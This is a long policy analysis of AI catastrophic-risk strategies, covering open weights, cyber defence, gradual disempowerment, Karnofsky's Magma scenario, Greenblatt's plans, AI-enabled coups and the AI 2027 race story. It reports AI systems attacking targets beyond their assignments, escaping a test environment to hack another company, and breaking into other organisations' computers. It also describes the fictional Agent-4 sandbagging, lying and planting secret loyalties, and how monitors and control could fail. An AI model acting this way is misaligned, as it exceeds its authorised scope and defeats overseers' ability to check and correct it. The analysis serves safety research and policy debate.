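Approved users also face a danger from the system itself. The Next Web reported in September on British government tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a hospital used such a system to look for holes in its own network, the system might break into a supplier's network. Defenders therefore need limits on what the system can reach as well as permission to use it.

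The effect of these programmes on people's safety is harder to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's grants for cybersecurity were important but insufficient. *AI #193* reports that by early November the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could compromise the Firefox browser. So about half a year of early access for defenders had not eliminated every serious vulnerability, although many more might have remained without it.

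The speed of repairs matters at least as much as the length of the head start. Suppose defenders fix a constant share of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. The table shows the share still vulnerable when an open-weight model with the same ability arrives.

| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 6 months | Still vulnerable after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 76% |
| 10% | 53% | 39% |
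| 30% | 12% | 4% |

At a repair rate of 10%, three extra months cut the vulnerable share from 53% to 39%. Tripling the rate to 30% would cut the share from 53% to 12% without any extra time. A large software company might manage 30%, while a school or small hospital may reach only about 3%. Early access to a model will not help an organisation that has no one to use it.

### Hardening software and biosecurity

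Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. They also want to extend bug bounties, which reward people for reporting weaknesses, beyond technology companies' products. Their main precedent is software that automatically searches for flaws. It has outperformed unaided people for years and is free to download, yet it became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. They admit that security was poor in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down some of the largest shopping sites.

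The push for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, is a current example of hardening. According to *AI #197*, eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to it. The newsletter warns that AI will break things nobody had considered, and that some of the results could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. That is an argument for resilience and for keeping the strongest models' weights private for a while.

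Patching software too quickly can also cause failures. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a week in November when cyber incidents rose again. Most came with assurances that no attack was involved, and the explanations included AI overloading systems and rushed repairs crashing them. Governments that push for faster patching should also pay for tests and backups.

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps in these checks by trying to get past them with AI's help. These measures help whether or not a terrorist uses AI. However, a company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes far longer to make and give to people. The case for withholding a model's weights is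 therefore stronger if the model substantially helps people make biological weapons than if it helps with most kinds of hacking.

Governments have done little of this so far. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan judged that there was work to do on catastrophic risks but that "we're on track". By May 2026, he and Kapoor were calling the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They explain that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a company. This explanation is convincing, but it also counts against their plan, which relies on governments to build resilience.

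### The case for and against open weights

Open weights let small companies, universities and poorer countries use strong AI without depending on one supplier. They also let independent researchers examine models directly, and let defenders run them on private data that they would never send to an AI company. Having many different models in use also offers protection. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and they expect similar trouble if most applications depend on one AI model.

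Critics of restrictions also object on grounds of liberty, because a ban on publishing model weights would mostly burden people who have harmed nobody. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it could help criminals. Courts and officials later undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The most serious argument against open weights is that developers can't take them back once they are published. Narayanan and Kapoor are prepared to change course, which is possible with a subsidy or a reporting rule, but a change of policy on open weights would affect only models that haven't been released yet.

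Many policymakers judge a release by its marginal risk, the extra danger it adds to what people can already do with other models or the internet. This is a fair test of a single release, but it can miss a gradual build-up. If each of five releases makes attackers 10% more capable than the one before, the total increase is 1.1⁵ − 1, or 61%. Reviewers should also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what was available two years earlier.

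A sensible middle course is to publish the strongest models only after defenders have had several months to use them, and to withhold models that give substantial help with biological weapons. A developer in another country could still publish a similar model, but this approach will be worthwhile if it gives slow-moving organisations time to fix their weaknesses.

### What companies, governments and researchers could do

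AI companies can choose early users who can fix widely shared software, and can tell governments roughly when open-weight models are likely to catch up. For companies that use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary engineering safeguards, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit.

Governments can regulate how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators could trace accidents to particular cars, but it is much harder to show which social media product caused which harm, and regulators were slow to act on social media. Governments should therefore require companies to report failures early, particularly where the damage is hard to trace.

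Researchers can find out how criminals use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is still poorly understood. Researchers could also measure whether a new AI ability helps attackers more than defenders in each field, since tests that only measure the help to attackers can't show this.

How to respond to job losses depends on how fast they happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They acknowledge that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, have already lost many jobs. If change takes decades, training and a stronger safety net may be enough, along with taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. If it takes a few years, many people will need an income before new jobs exist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread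 use of AI could leave people unable to afford basic necessities, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AI has spread, by meeting those needs directly.

Companies could help by warning workers and governments before automating a large group of jobs. It is harder to support people without leaving them dependent on whoever pays.

### Losing influence without a disaster

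Society might lose control of its future gradually, without the kind of shock that resilience is designed for. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

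Competition could push people out of decisions even if no AI system plots against anyone. A company that insists on human review loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers worries about falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as a partial precedent, because these governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them.

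People might lose economic influence for a long time without noticing, because they could be getting richer. If human incomes start at 60% of an economy and double while the economy grows tenfold, their share falls to 12% (60% × 2 ÷ 10). People can then buy twice as much but have far less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, so that people struggle to afford necessities.

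Kulveit and colleagues support progressive taxes on AI revenue, but warn that taxing AI and sharing out the money would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Owning capital may not be enough protection either. The paper cites Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite owning a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor take these systemic harms seriously but doubt that they threaten human survival. They expect people to stay in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Yet they accept that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails, because the person starts approving decisions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful competitor, so they rely on audits and monitoring instead. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can check AI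 well enough, and cheaply enough, for careful companies to survive. That may be possible in aviation, where mistakes are visible and expensive, but may not be in lobbying or advertising, where a system can serve its owner well while harming everyone else.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different part of the argument, the assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. The objection has some merit, because mass unemployment could shrink the markets that pay for new data centres, or bring to power a government that closes them. But AI companies and armies could also replace consumers as the main buyers, so people could keep losing power.

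Voters could still act while the economy needs them. *AI #197* describes many people saying they oppose handing the future to AI, and many also recognising how strong the pressure to do so would be. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, partly because countries that adopt them could fall behind those that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

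### Signs that the plan is failing

A plan based on resilience needs warning signs agreed in advance, because each step towards failure can look tolerable on its own. Several of the signs below draw on measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up faster than hospitals and utilities make repairs | Staged access is not buying enough time | Delay publication of weights and pay for repairs directly |
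| Damage from attacks keeps rising although defenders have the same tools | AI favours attackers in that field | Restrict that ability and redesign the systems under attack |
| Organisations give AI important decisions without first testing it on minor ones | The usual limits on adoption are failing | Require trials and a way to reverse decisions |
| Labour's share of national income falls for several years | Workers are losing economic influence | Spread ownership and protect incomes by law |
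| AI systems make more spending decisions that nobody reviews | Control is passing from people to AI | Limit unsupervised spending |
| Laws become too complex to follow without AI | Citizens are losing their hold on government | Require laws that people can understand |

No single sign is conclusive. Labour's share of income could fall because of trade or monopoly, and reported attacks could rise because organisations get better at detecting them. By the time labour's share has clearly fallen, workers may already have lost much of the bargaining power they would need to get a response. Unreviewed spending by AI systems is likely to rise earlier, and governments could ask large companies to start reporting it now.

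## If one developer is months ahead of the rest

Once powerful AI has spread, one company's restraint achieves little, because people can get a similar system elsewhere. A developer with a clear lead has more influence. It can spend part of the lead making its system safe, and may then be able to use that system to protect everyone from less careful developers. In 2022 Karnofsky worked through how his imagined company Magma might do this.

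In this scenario, Magma is within a year of developing transformative AI and has a lead of six months to two years over other developers. It plans to train a system on human ratings of the system's work across a very wide range of tasks. The scenario can last longer than the initial lead because Magma tries to stay ahead by using each safe system to help build the next one.

Magma's partner is IAIA, an imagined international AI agency with a name modelled on that of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. IAIA tracks projects that could produce transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It might be a private non-profit that companies let in voluntarily, or a treaty-backed agency. Karnofsky mostly assumed that its influence would come from its reputation, with staff so good that governments would follow its advice by default. A legislature might authorise ministers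 in advance to act on that advice quickly.

Karnofsky divided the story into three phases. In Phase 1, nobody has a system that is both transformative and safe. Phase 2 begins when Magma has one, while less careful developers could still deploy dangerous systems. Phase 3 begins when the risk of that is very low worldwide.

### Phase 1: before a safe system exists

Karnofsky listed six kinds of action that cautious companies and governments can take: alignment work, threat assessment, avoiding races, selective information sharing, global monitoring and defensive deployment. Only defensive deployment has to wait for Phase 2.

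Magma's main task is alignment work. The company can build limited systems without the ambitious aims that make AI dangerous. It can use some AI systems to check others, while making it hard for them to collude. It can also look for signs of danger in a system's internal workings rather than relying on its behavior. Karnofsky expected commercial pressure to produce too little of this work, because customers would be satisfied even with a system that behaves well only while people can stop it.

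Threat assessment means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and showing the results to others. Ordinary use may not reveal the danger, so researchers may have to build AI systems that audit other systems, or train a fairly weak system to behave dangerously so they can study it. Evidence of great danger could persuade rivals to slow down, while evidence of little danger could let careful developers move faster, making them more likely to stay ahead.

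To avoid a race, Magma can make deals with its rivals, from sharing safety research to a full merger. The companies could also own shares in each other. Suppose two companies race, and the winner earns 100 and the loser nothing. If each owns 30% of the other, the winner keeps 70 and the loser gets 30, so the gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 40. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a smaller gap makes everyone more careful. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once Magma was clearly ahead, because companies that each expect to win have little reason to settle. The companies would need to design the deals carefully to avoid breaking antitrust law.

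Selective information sharing means choosing who gets which information. Magma can publish methods that make AI safer, share evidence of what its systems can do only with developers it trusts, and keep its model weights secret. However, much of the information belongs in more than one category. A demonstration that an AI system can break into a bank's computers is a warning, but less careful developers also learn from it that such a system is possible and worth building. Karnofsky left open how Magma and IAIA would decide which developers are cautious enough to trust.

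Global monitoring is mainly IAIA's task. In Karnofsky's scenario, this monitoring grows in stages. Researchers develop tests for dangerous AI, the leading companies promise not to build or deploy systems that fail them, and employees and investors press newer companies to promise the same. Governments then write the tests into laws and treaties. IAIA can endorse companies that cooperate, which helps them recruit, and firms that rent out computing power might give them priority. IAIA can also recommend penalties or closure for companies that refuse to cooperate.

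Throughout Phase 1, Magma needs very strong security, both to stop outsiders from stealing its weights and to contain systems it has not yet aligned. The world moves to Phase 2 when Magma can be confident that at least one of its systems is both very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky avoided saying that Magma would then have "solved" alignment. A method that works for one system in one setting may fail for a more capable successor, so Magma will have to make this judgement repeatedly.

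### Phase 2: using safe systems against dangerous ones

Defensive deployment rests on the hope that cautious developers and governments together will always be strong enough to stop incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. If cautious developers stopped working on AI, the incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems. Karnofsky therefore wanted Magma to hold a system back until it was confident the system was safe, and then deploy it urgently.

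A safe system could find and repair security holes before a misaligned system exploits them, search Magma's data for signs that such a system is active, and help Magma align more capable successors. It could also advise Magma and IAIA on what to do next. Ordinary commercial use would also help, because a misaligned system would find it harder to earn money or win allies in an economy full of equally capable safe systems.

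IAIA could use the same technology to check whether developers are keeping agreements. It could also raise its standards by requiring any system above a certain level of ability to do at least as well on alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best known methods. Karnofsky suggested that Magma might sell some products only in countries that let IAIA inspect their AI projects.

People could still misuse an aligned system. Magma could train its systems to refuse dangerous requests and set different limits for different users, much as background checks and official roles affect which weapons a person may buy. But somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous. Karnofsky considered that question unsettled and said he had little earlier work on misuse to draw on.

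Defensive deployment could fail if Magma's alignment methods stop working as its systems become more capable, or if a reckless developer invests more and overtakes it. It could also fail if attack is so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times the resources. The risk also grows with the number of dangerous systems. If safe systems stop each one with a 98% probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with five dangerous systems and 64% with 50. Defensive deployment can therefore supplement monitoring, but it can't replace it unless the defence is almost perfect.

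### Last-resort measures

In Phase 1 or Phase 2, Magma or IAIA may conclude that somebody is about to deploy a catastrophic system and that milder measures will not prevent it. In that case, Karnofsky thought IAIA might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development worldwide by any means necessary, including threats of military action and cyberattacks. He cited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and gases that damage the ozone layer as precedents for suppressing a technology.

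In his view, whoever approaches a government should already know the people there and how they are likely to react, because a frightened minister might decide to deploy the most advanced AI available before a rival does. Governments could use AI for surveillance or weapons to enforce the ban, but only if those systems are very probably safe. Deploying a risky system to forestall a riskier one would be a last resort.

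He also expected that governments would have to act on limited information, which is a serious weakness in any plan that involves force. Suppose IAIA examines 1,000 projects, 50 of them dangerous, and flags 90% of the dangerous projects but also 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. That error rate may be tolerable for ordering an inspection but is too high for an air strike.

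### Phase 3: after the danger of misalignment has passed

By Phase 3, many developers may be using advanced, aligned systems. The main danger is then that people or governments will use those systems to take power from others and perhaps keep it permanently.

Karnofsky sketched two versions of this scenario. In one, several parties make credible attempts to dominate the world. He suggested that Magma might help a beneficial coalition prevail and lobby it to govern well, while IAIA might try to broker an enforceable compromise, such as letting different parties govern different regions. In the other version, today's governments mostly remain in place and respect one another's borders. Magma's best contribution might then be to develop technology that makes people more capable, in the hope that moral progress follows.

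Phase 3 is the least developed part of the analysis. Karnofsky holds that supporters of a good plan should be able to announce it. Helping a coalition to dominate the world also fits badly with that test, because anyone outside the coalition would have reason to oppose Magma from the start.

### How lead time and political will change the plan

Magma is willing to sacrifice a lot for safety, and the world around it is fairly cooperative. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asks how the plan should change if that willingness is greater or smaller. He describes four plans and a fifth case in which hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk.

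| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate internationally | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI's abilities |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Urgent alignment work, then a quick and perhaps "janky" handoff to AI |
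| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | The team uses limited computing power to get what safety research it can from AI |
| E | Almost nobody | None | People concerned about the risk try to create more political will |

A handoff is the point at which a company lets AI systems take over building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. Magma's lead of six months to two years would give it more time than most companies would have under Plan C, but both scenarios rely mainly on one company's willingness to wait.

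Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. A campaign that shifted five percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would therefore lower the overall risk by 3.4 points, a large effect for a modest political shift. Even so, Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

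AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A instead. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt is among the six authors named in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. The two recommendations are compatible because Plan A may be best for the world, even though a safety researcher at an AI company can do far more about Plan C or D than about US-China relations.

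Stronger political will might not lead to the intended plan either. One reader of *AI 2040* commented that politicians alarmed enough to agree to a treaty with China might take over the AI companies instead, since voters dislike them and the legal powers to do so already exist.

### When to spend the lead

A company on Plan C has too little time to be careful at every stage, so it has to choose when to pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains a rough draft of a roadmap for this case, which assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company keeps making its AI systems more capable until they could take over AI research and safety work if they were also aligned. It then pauses, uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and hands that work over to them. It saves the rest of the lead because the AI systems will also need time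 to proceed carefully.

The company pauses this late because more capable systems can do more safety research in each month of the pause. If AI triples the pace of safety work, a six-month pause produces as much as an 18-month pause would have before AI could help. The company is betting that it can control its systems until the pause begins. If its control methods are likely to fail sooner, it may need to pause sooner.

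Poor security can make it easier for the leader to slow down. If a foreign rival advances mostly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the rival slows down whenever the leader does, so the leader loses very little by waiting. The leader could then slow down early and go only as fast as the rival would by itself. This would gain it time, but the same poor security would let the rival steal whatever the leader eventually built.

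The roadmap also considers a company that stops improving its AI and lets a rival overtake it. The company could put all its resources into safety research, offer the results to the new leader, and show governments that it takes the danger seriously enough to give up its position. The roadmap describes this as politically very unlikely, because chief executives will want to stay ahead, and a new leader might not use the methods it received. But the company's own doubts about this option deserve some suspicion, because believing that rivals would ignore its advice also gives it a convenient reason to keep going.

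Plan C would still be dangerous. The roadmap says a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, and it predicts that real companies will do worse. It expects them to increase their systems' abilities too quickly and never properly decide to hand over control, so that AI ends up in charge because people can no longer keep up with what it is doing.

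### What each party could do beforehand

Magma could not create the necessary working relationships and internal rules in a few months, so Karnofsky wanted AI companies to start early. They could practise deciding what research to publish, prepare contracts for sharing information with trusted competitors, and get to know the officials they would call in an emergency. They could also build systems that are particularly useful for safety, such as ones that find security holes or notice when another AI system misbehaves. And they need governance that allows them to give up profit, because shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a lucrative but dangerous system.

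A company also needs to know what to neglect when time is short. Redwood Research's plan includes rules of thumb for dividing limited resources between goals as the situation changes. The plan is a rough guide for insiders, and outsiders could not use it to hold the company to its promises, so companies also need public commitments like those in their safety frameworks.

Governments can make a long lead more useful or lengthen it. They could tell companies which safety agreements antitrust law permits, train officials who can judge evidence about AI, and work out the details of emergency laws in advance. In 2022 Karnofsky doubted that heavy regulation would be productive yet, but thought preparing for it would make later action much easier. Under Plan B, the US government would secure one to three years for safety work, which is more time than most leading companies could devote to it on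 their own. A government that responded to news of a breakthrough by demanding faster deployment would take that time away.

Outside researchers can develop the tests that both Magma and IAIA depend on. They can study how an agency might monitor AI projects without exposing trade secrets, and practise combining information from several companies into advice that governments can use. They can also make safety methods cheaper. A method that doubles the cost of a system may be useless to a company with three months to spare, but the company and its competitors might all adopt one that adds 5%.

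### What the plan takes for granted

Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both do what is good for humanity in practice, and that each believes this of the other. He chose this "relatively rosy" setup to bring out as many strategies as he could. If Magma distrusted IAIA, it would have to rely on steps it could take alone, and IAIA might come to treat it as an opponent. The plan would then lose most of its monitoring, and rivals would have only Magma's assurance that its system was safe. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky acknowledged that his success stories depend on these two organisations making many good choices, though he thought the world had some chance even without them.

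The plan also assumes that Magma knows how long its lead is. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be 4, 8, 12 or 16 months, for an average of 10. If Magma plans nine months of safety work, a rival will overtake it before it finishes in half of these cases. If it plans only three months, it will always finish in time, but it may waste more than a year of its lead. Better information about rivals would help, but they have reasons to hide their progress. A single theft or a few departing researchers could also end the lead.

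Judging safety may be harder still. Karnofsky thought the outlook would be much better if Magma's systems passed the important tests on the first try. To see why, suppose half of all systems are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those and passes every safe system. A system that passes on its first try has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. But if Magma retrains each failed system until it passes, and the retraining only teaches the system to hide the problem, then every system eventually passes and half of them are still dangerous. A company under pressure will be strongly tempted to retrain and test again.

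Events in 2026 give reason to doubt that companies can control the models they test. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discussed a case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. He thought loss of control was more likely than not if developers keep racing as they are now, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to understand.

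Some people oppose supporting even a careful leader. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction*, Karnofsky called support for successful but careful AI projects highly controversial and noted that many of his readers seemed to assume it did more harm than good. Their worry is understandable, because a new careful company adds a competitor and may become less careful under pressure from investors and rivals. The case for such a company is strongest if it would replace a reckless leader, and weakest if it would join a race between developers who are already fairly cautious.

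### If the leader or a few insiders seize power

A leader with an overwhelming advantage in AI could use it to protect the world or to rule it, depending on their intentions. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how company executives, heads of state or military officials could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because an AI system that faithfully obeys one person is very useful to someone planning a coup.

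Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only them. They could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else. Or they could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy.

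A secret loyalty could spread from a company into an army. A chief executive could replace senior engineers with obedient AI systems and tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. No human engineer would have to take part, and each generation would pass the loyalty to the next. Eventually the military could buy robots or drones with the same loyalty. Inspectors might miss it because their own AI is weaker than the company's, or because the company does not let them see how it trained the system.

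According to Forethought, the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project develops the most advanced AI. The military might then depend on that project to both build and check its systems. The project's leaders might also be able to hack into many military systems at once, or use AI and robots to design and build weapons in secret. A coup would not require a fully automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

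A leader could also gain power more gradually. A president with exclusive access to superhuman political advice might win elections by large margins, prosecute opponents selectively and remove the limits on his office one at a time. AI labour would help by letting him use many legal powers that governments now leave unused for lack of staff.

Forethought proposes safeguards of three kinds.

| Safeguard | AI developers | Governments | Independent researchers and campaigners |
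|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use | Train AI to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties | Ban partisan use of government AI, and let no one person command enough military AI for a coup | Draft such rules and argue for them |
| Technical enforcement | Log and review use, allow audits of models and training data, and apply security rules to senior executives too | Require these measures by law or in contracts | Develop better ways to detect secret loyalties |
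| Several holders of power | Share information and AI capabilities with other parties, and divide authority over development | Oversee companies, and avoid a single central project unless it is needed to reduce other risks | Build agreement that nobody should be able to seize power |

Buying military AI from several suppliers shows both the value and the limits of these measures. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of selling systems with secret loyalties. The chance that all three do is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. The measure therefore works only if the uncompromised forces would fight the compromised ones. It also fails if all three suppliers used the same company's AI to design their products.

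A determined ruler could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that one side cannot change some of them alone, such as a contract that limits how a government uses AI, and that many people seize power only when they get an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't know who will end up ahead also have a reason to agree to limits on everyone. This last argument is best made early, because a company in a close race is much easier to persuade than one that already knows it has won.

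These safeguards can conflict with protection against misuse by the public. In *Buck's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that misuse by the public and misuse by a developer's own executives need different solutions. A company can stop terrorists by restricting what its customers do with AI, but those restrictions don't stop its executives. If only a few executives can use the full system, the restrictions may make a coup easier. Forethought recommends that developers share AI's general abilities in intellectual work and strategy with the public. If that would create other dangers, it recommends sharing them with many of the developers' own staff, their auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. It recommends close oversight of weapons development and powerful hacking abilities.

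Plans for dealing with misaligned AI can also make a coup easier. The Plan C roadmap lists ways a leading developer might stop competitors from building dangerous systems, including hacking them, planting secret loyalties in their AI and taking over the world. A company that prepared these options for good reasons would have most of what it needed to misuse them. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader added that a person attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because he would have to trust his AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. Auditing AI systems for hidden aims therefore helps protect against both coups and AI takeover.

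### How far 2026 resembles this pathway

In late November 2026, the best public models were nearly equal in capability, and as far as outsiders could tell, no company had a lead like Magma's. A company without such a lead would have to expect a rival to pass it if it spent nine months on safety work. A company could have a larger lead with an unreleased model, but to rely on that lead, it would have to be confident that no rival was hiding a similar model.

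Anthropic carried out a limited form of the plan's defensive deployment when it released Claude Mythos Preview early to defenders. But it could not count on other developers taking long to build a comparable system, and no agency has the standing that Karnofsky gave to IAIA.

As a group, the leading American companies are much closer to Magma's position. Their lead of perhaps three to six months over open-weight models, many of them Chinese, falls within the two to nine months that Greenblatt assumes for Plan C. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI slowed down together, they could spend most of those months on safety before anyone else caught up. The roadmap allows for a similar approach, in which the US government regulates its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. Without such an agreement or law, the lead does little for safety, because any of the three that slowed down alone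 would fall behind the other two within weeks.

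## If several companies race while AI speeds up AI research

The near tie between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI becomes a safety problem when AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, because each new model then arrives sooner but may take just as long to check. The tie would mostly be a commercial problem if AI improved at a steady pace.

### How faster research uses up a small lead

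Suppose a company needs three months of safety work for every year's worth of progress in AI capabilities, and does both at the same time. At the normal pace, it finishes the safety work nine months early. If AI makes research four times as fast but safety work still takes three months, the two finish together. At ten times the pace, the year's worth of progress takes 1.2 months, so the company has to pause for 1.8 months to finish the safety work. A company with a two-month lead could do this only once without losing its lead.

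If AI also made the safety work three times as fast, that work would take one month and the company would not have to stop. So the danger depends largely on whether AI helps as much with safety as with capabilities. It may help less with safety, because a computer can check whether a new training method gives better scores, while working out whether a model has hidden aims takes judgement. The model may also be trying to mislead the people studying it.

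Faster research also makes it worse to fall behind. At ten times the normal pace, a two-month lead equals 20 months of ordinary progress, so a company that stops for long may face a much stronger rival.

Research may never accelerate this much, because software discoveries could get harder to find, developers may have to retrain each new model from scratch, and experiments need expensive computing power. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists these possible obstacles but treats none as decisive. It also warns that the acceleration might come just as dangerous abilities appear and older alignment methods stop working.

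So far, AI seems to be speeding up AI research, but only to a limited extent. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. The two figures use different baselines, but the gap between them suggests that much of the extra code doesn't turn into progress.

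### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows such a race month by month. Its main characters work at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose closest rival is a Chinese company called DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of systems and uses each one to speed up work on the next.

| Date in the story | System | Pace of research on algorithms, compared with no AI help | What the system can do |
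|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Write code well under supervision |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Carry out much of the research engineering |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Code better than the best human engineers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 times | Do AI research better than any person |

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model built by the leading US company, OpenBrain, in February 2027. The theft keeps the Chinese company DeepCent close behind. OpenBrain later runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but its research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because the company lacks the computing power to test all the copies' ideas. Research speeds up sharply when AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run.

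Agent-3 has learned to tell people what they want to hear, but it isn't plotting against them. Agent-4 has aims of its own and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. OpenBrain's staff can no longer follow Agent-4's work, so they rely on Agent-3 to watch it. They notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been holding back on purpose.

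In October 2027 somebody leaks these findings to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is about two months behind. The committee's decision determines which of the two endings follows.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 and accepts quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the government's trust and eventually makes a deal with China's equally misaligned AI. In 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

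In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, brings in outside researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker system whose written reasoning people can read, and builds safer successors from it. The US President has OpenBrain's American rivals hand over most of their computing power to preserve OpenBrain's lead, raising the company's share of the world's total from about 20% to 50%. People survive, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not recommend this ending as a plan.

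The committee faces the same evidence and the same rival in both endings. DeepCent is two months behind, and with research running at 50 times the normal pace, that gap equals more than eight years of ordinary research. But the committee still has only two months to find out whether it can trust Agent-4. A company that waits for proof of misalignment before slowing down could easily run out of time.

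Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and found most of the other predictions on track. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's later forecast of mid-2028 for a similar system. This calculation assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful because progress accelerates in the story.

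In the story, OpenBrain's closest rival is in China. The real leading companies of late 2026 are all American, which is a hopeful difference because one government could regulate them all.

### The calls to slow down, June to November 2026

In June Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American said the idea lacked detail. In July employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* explains that pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI's abilities to gain time for other precautions. During the year, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into other organisations' computers.

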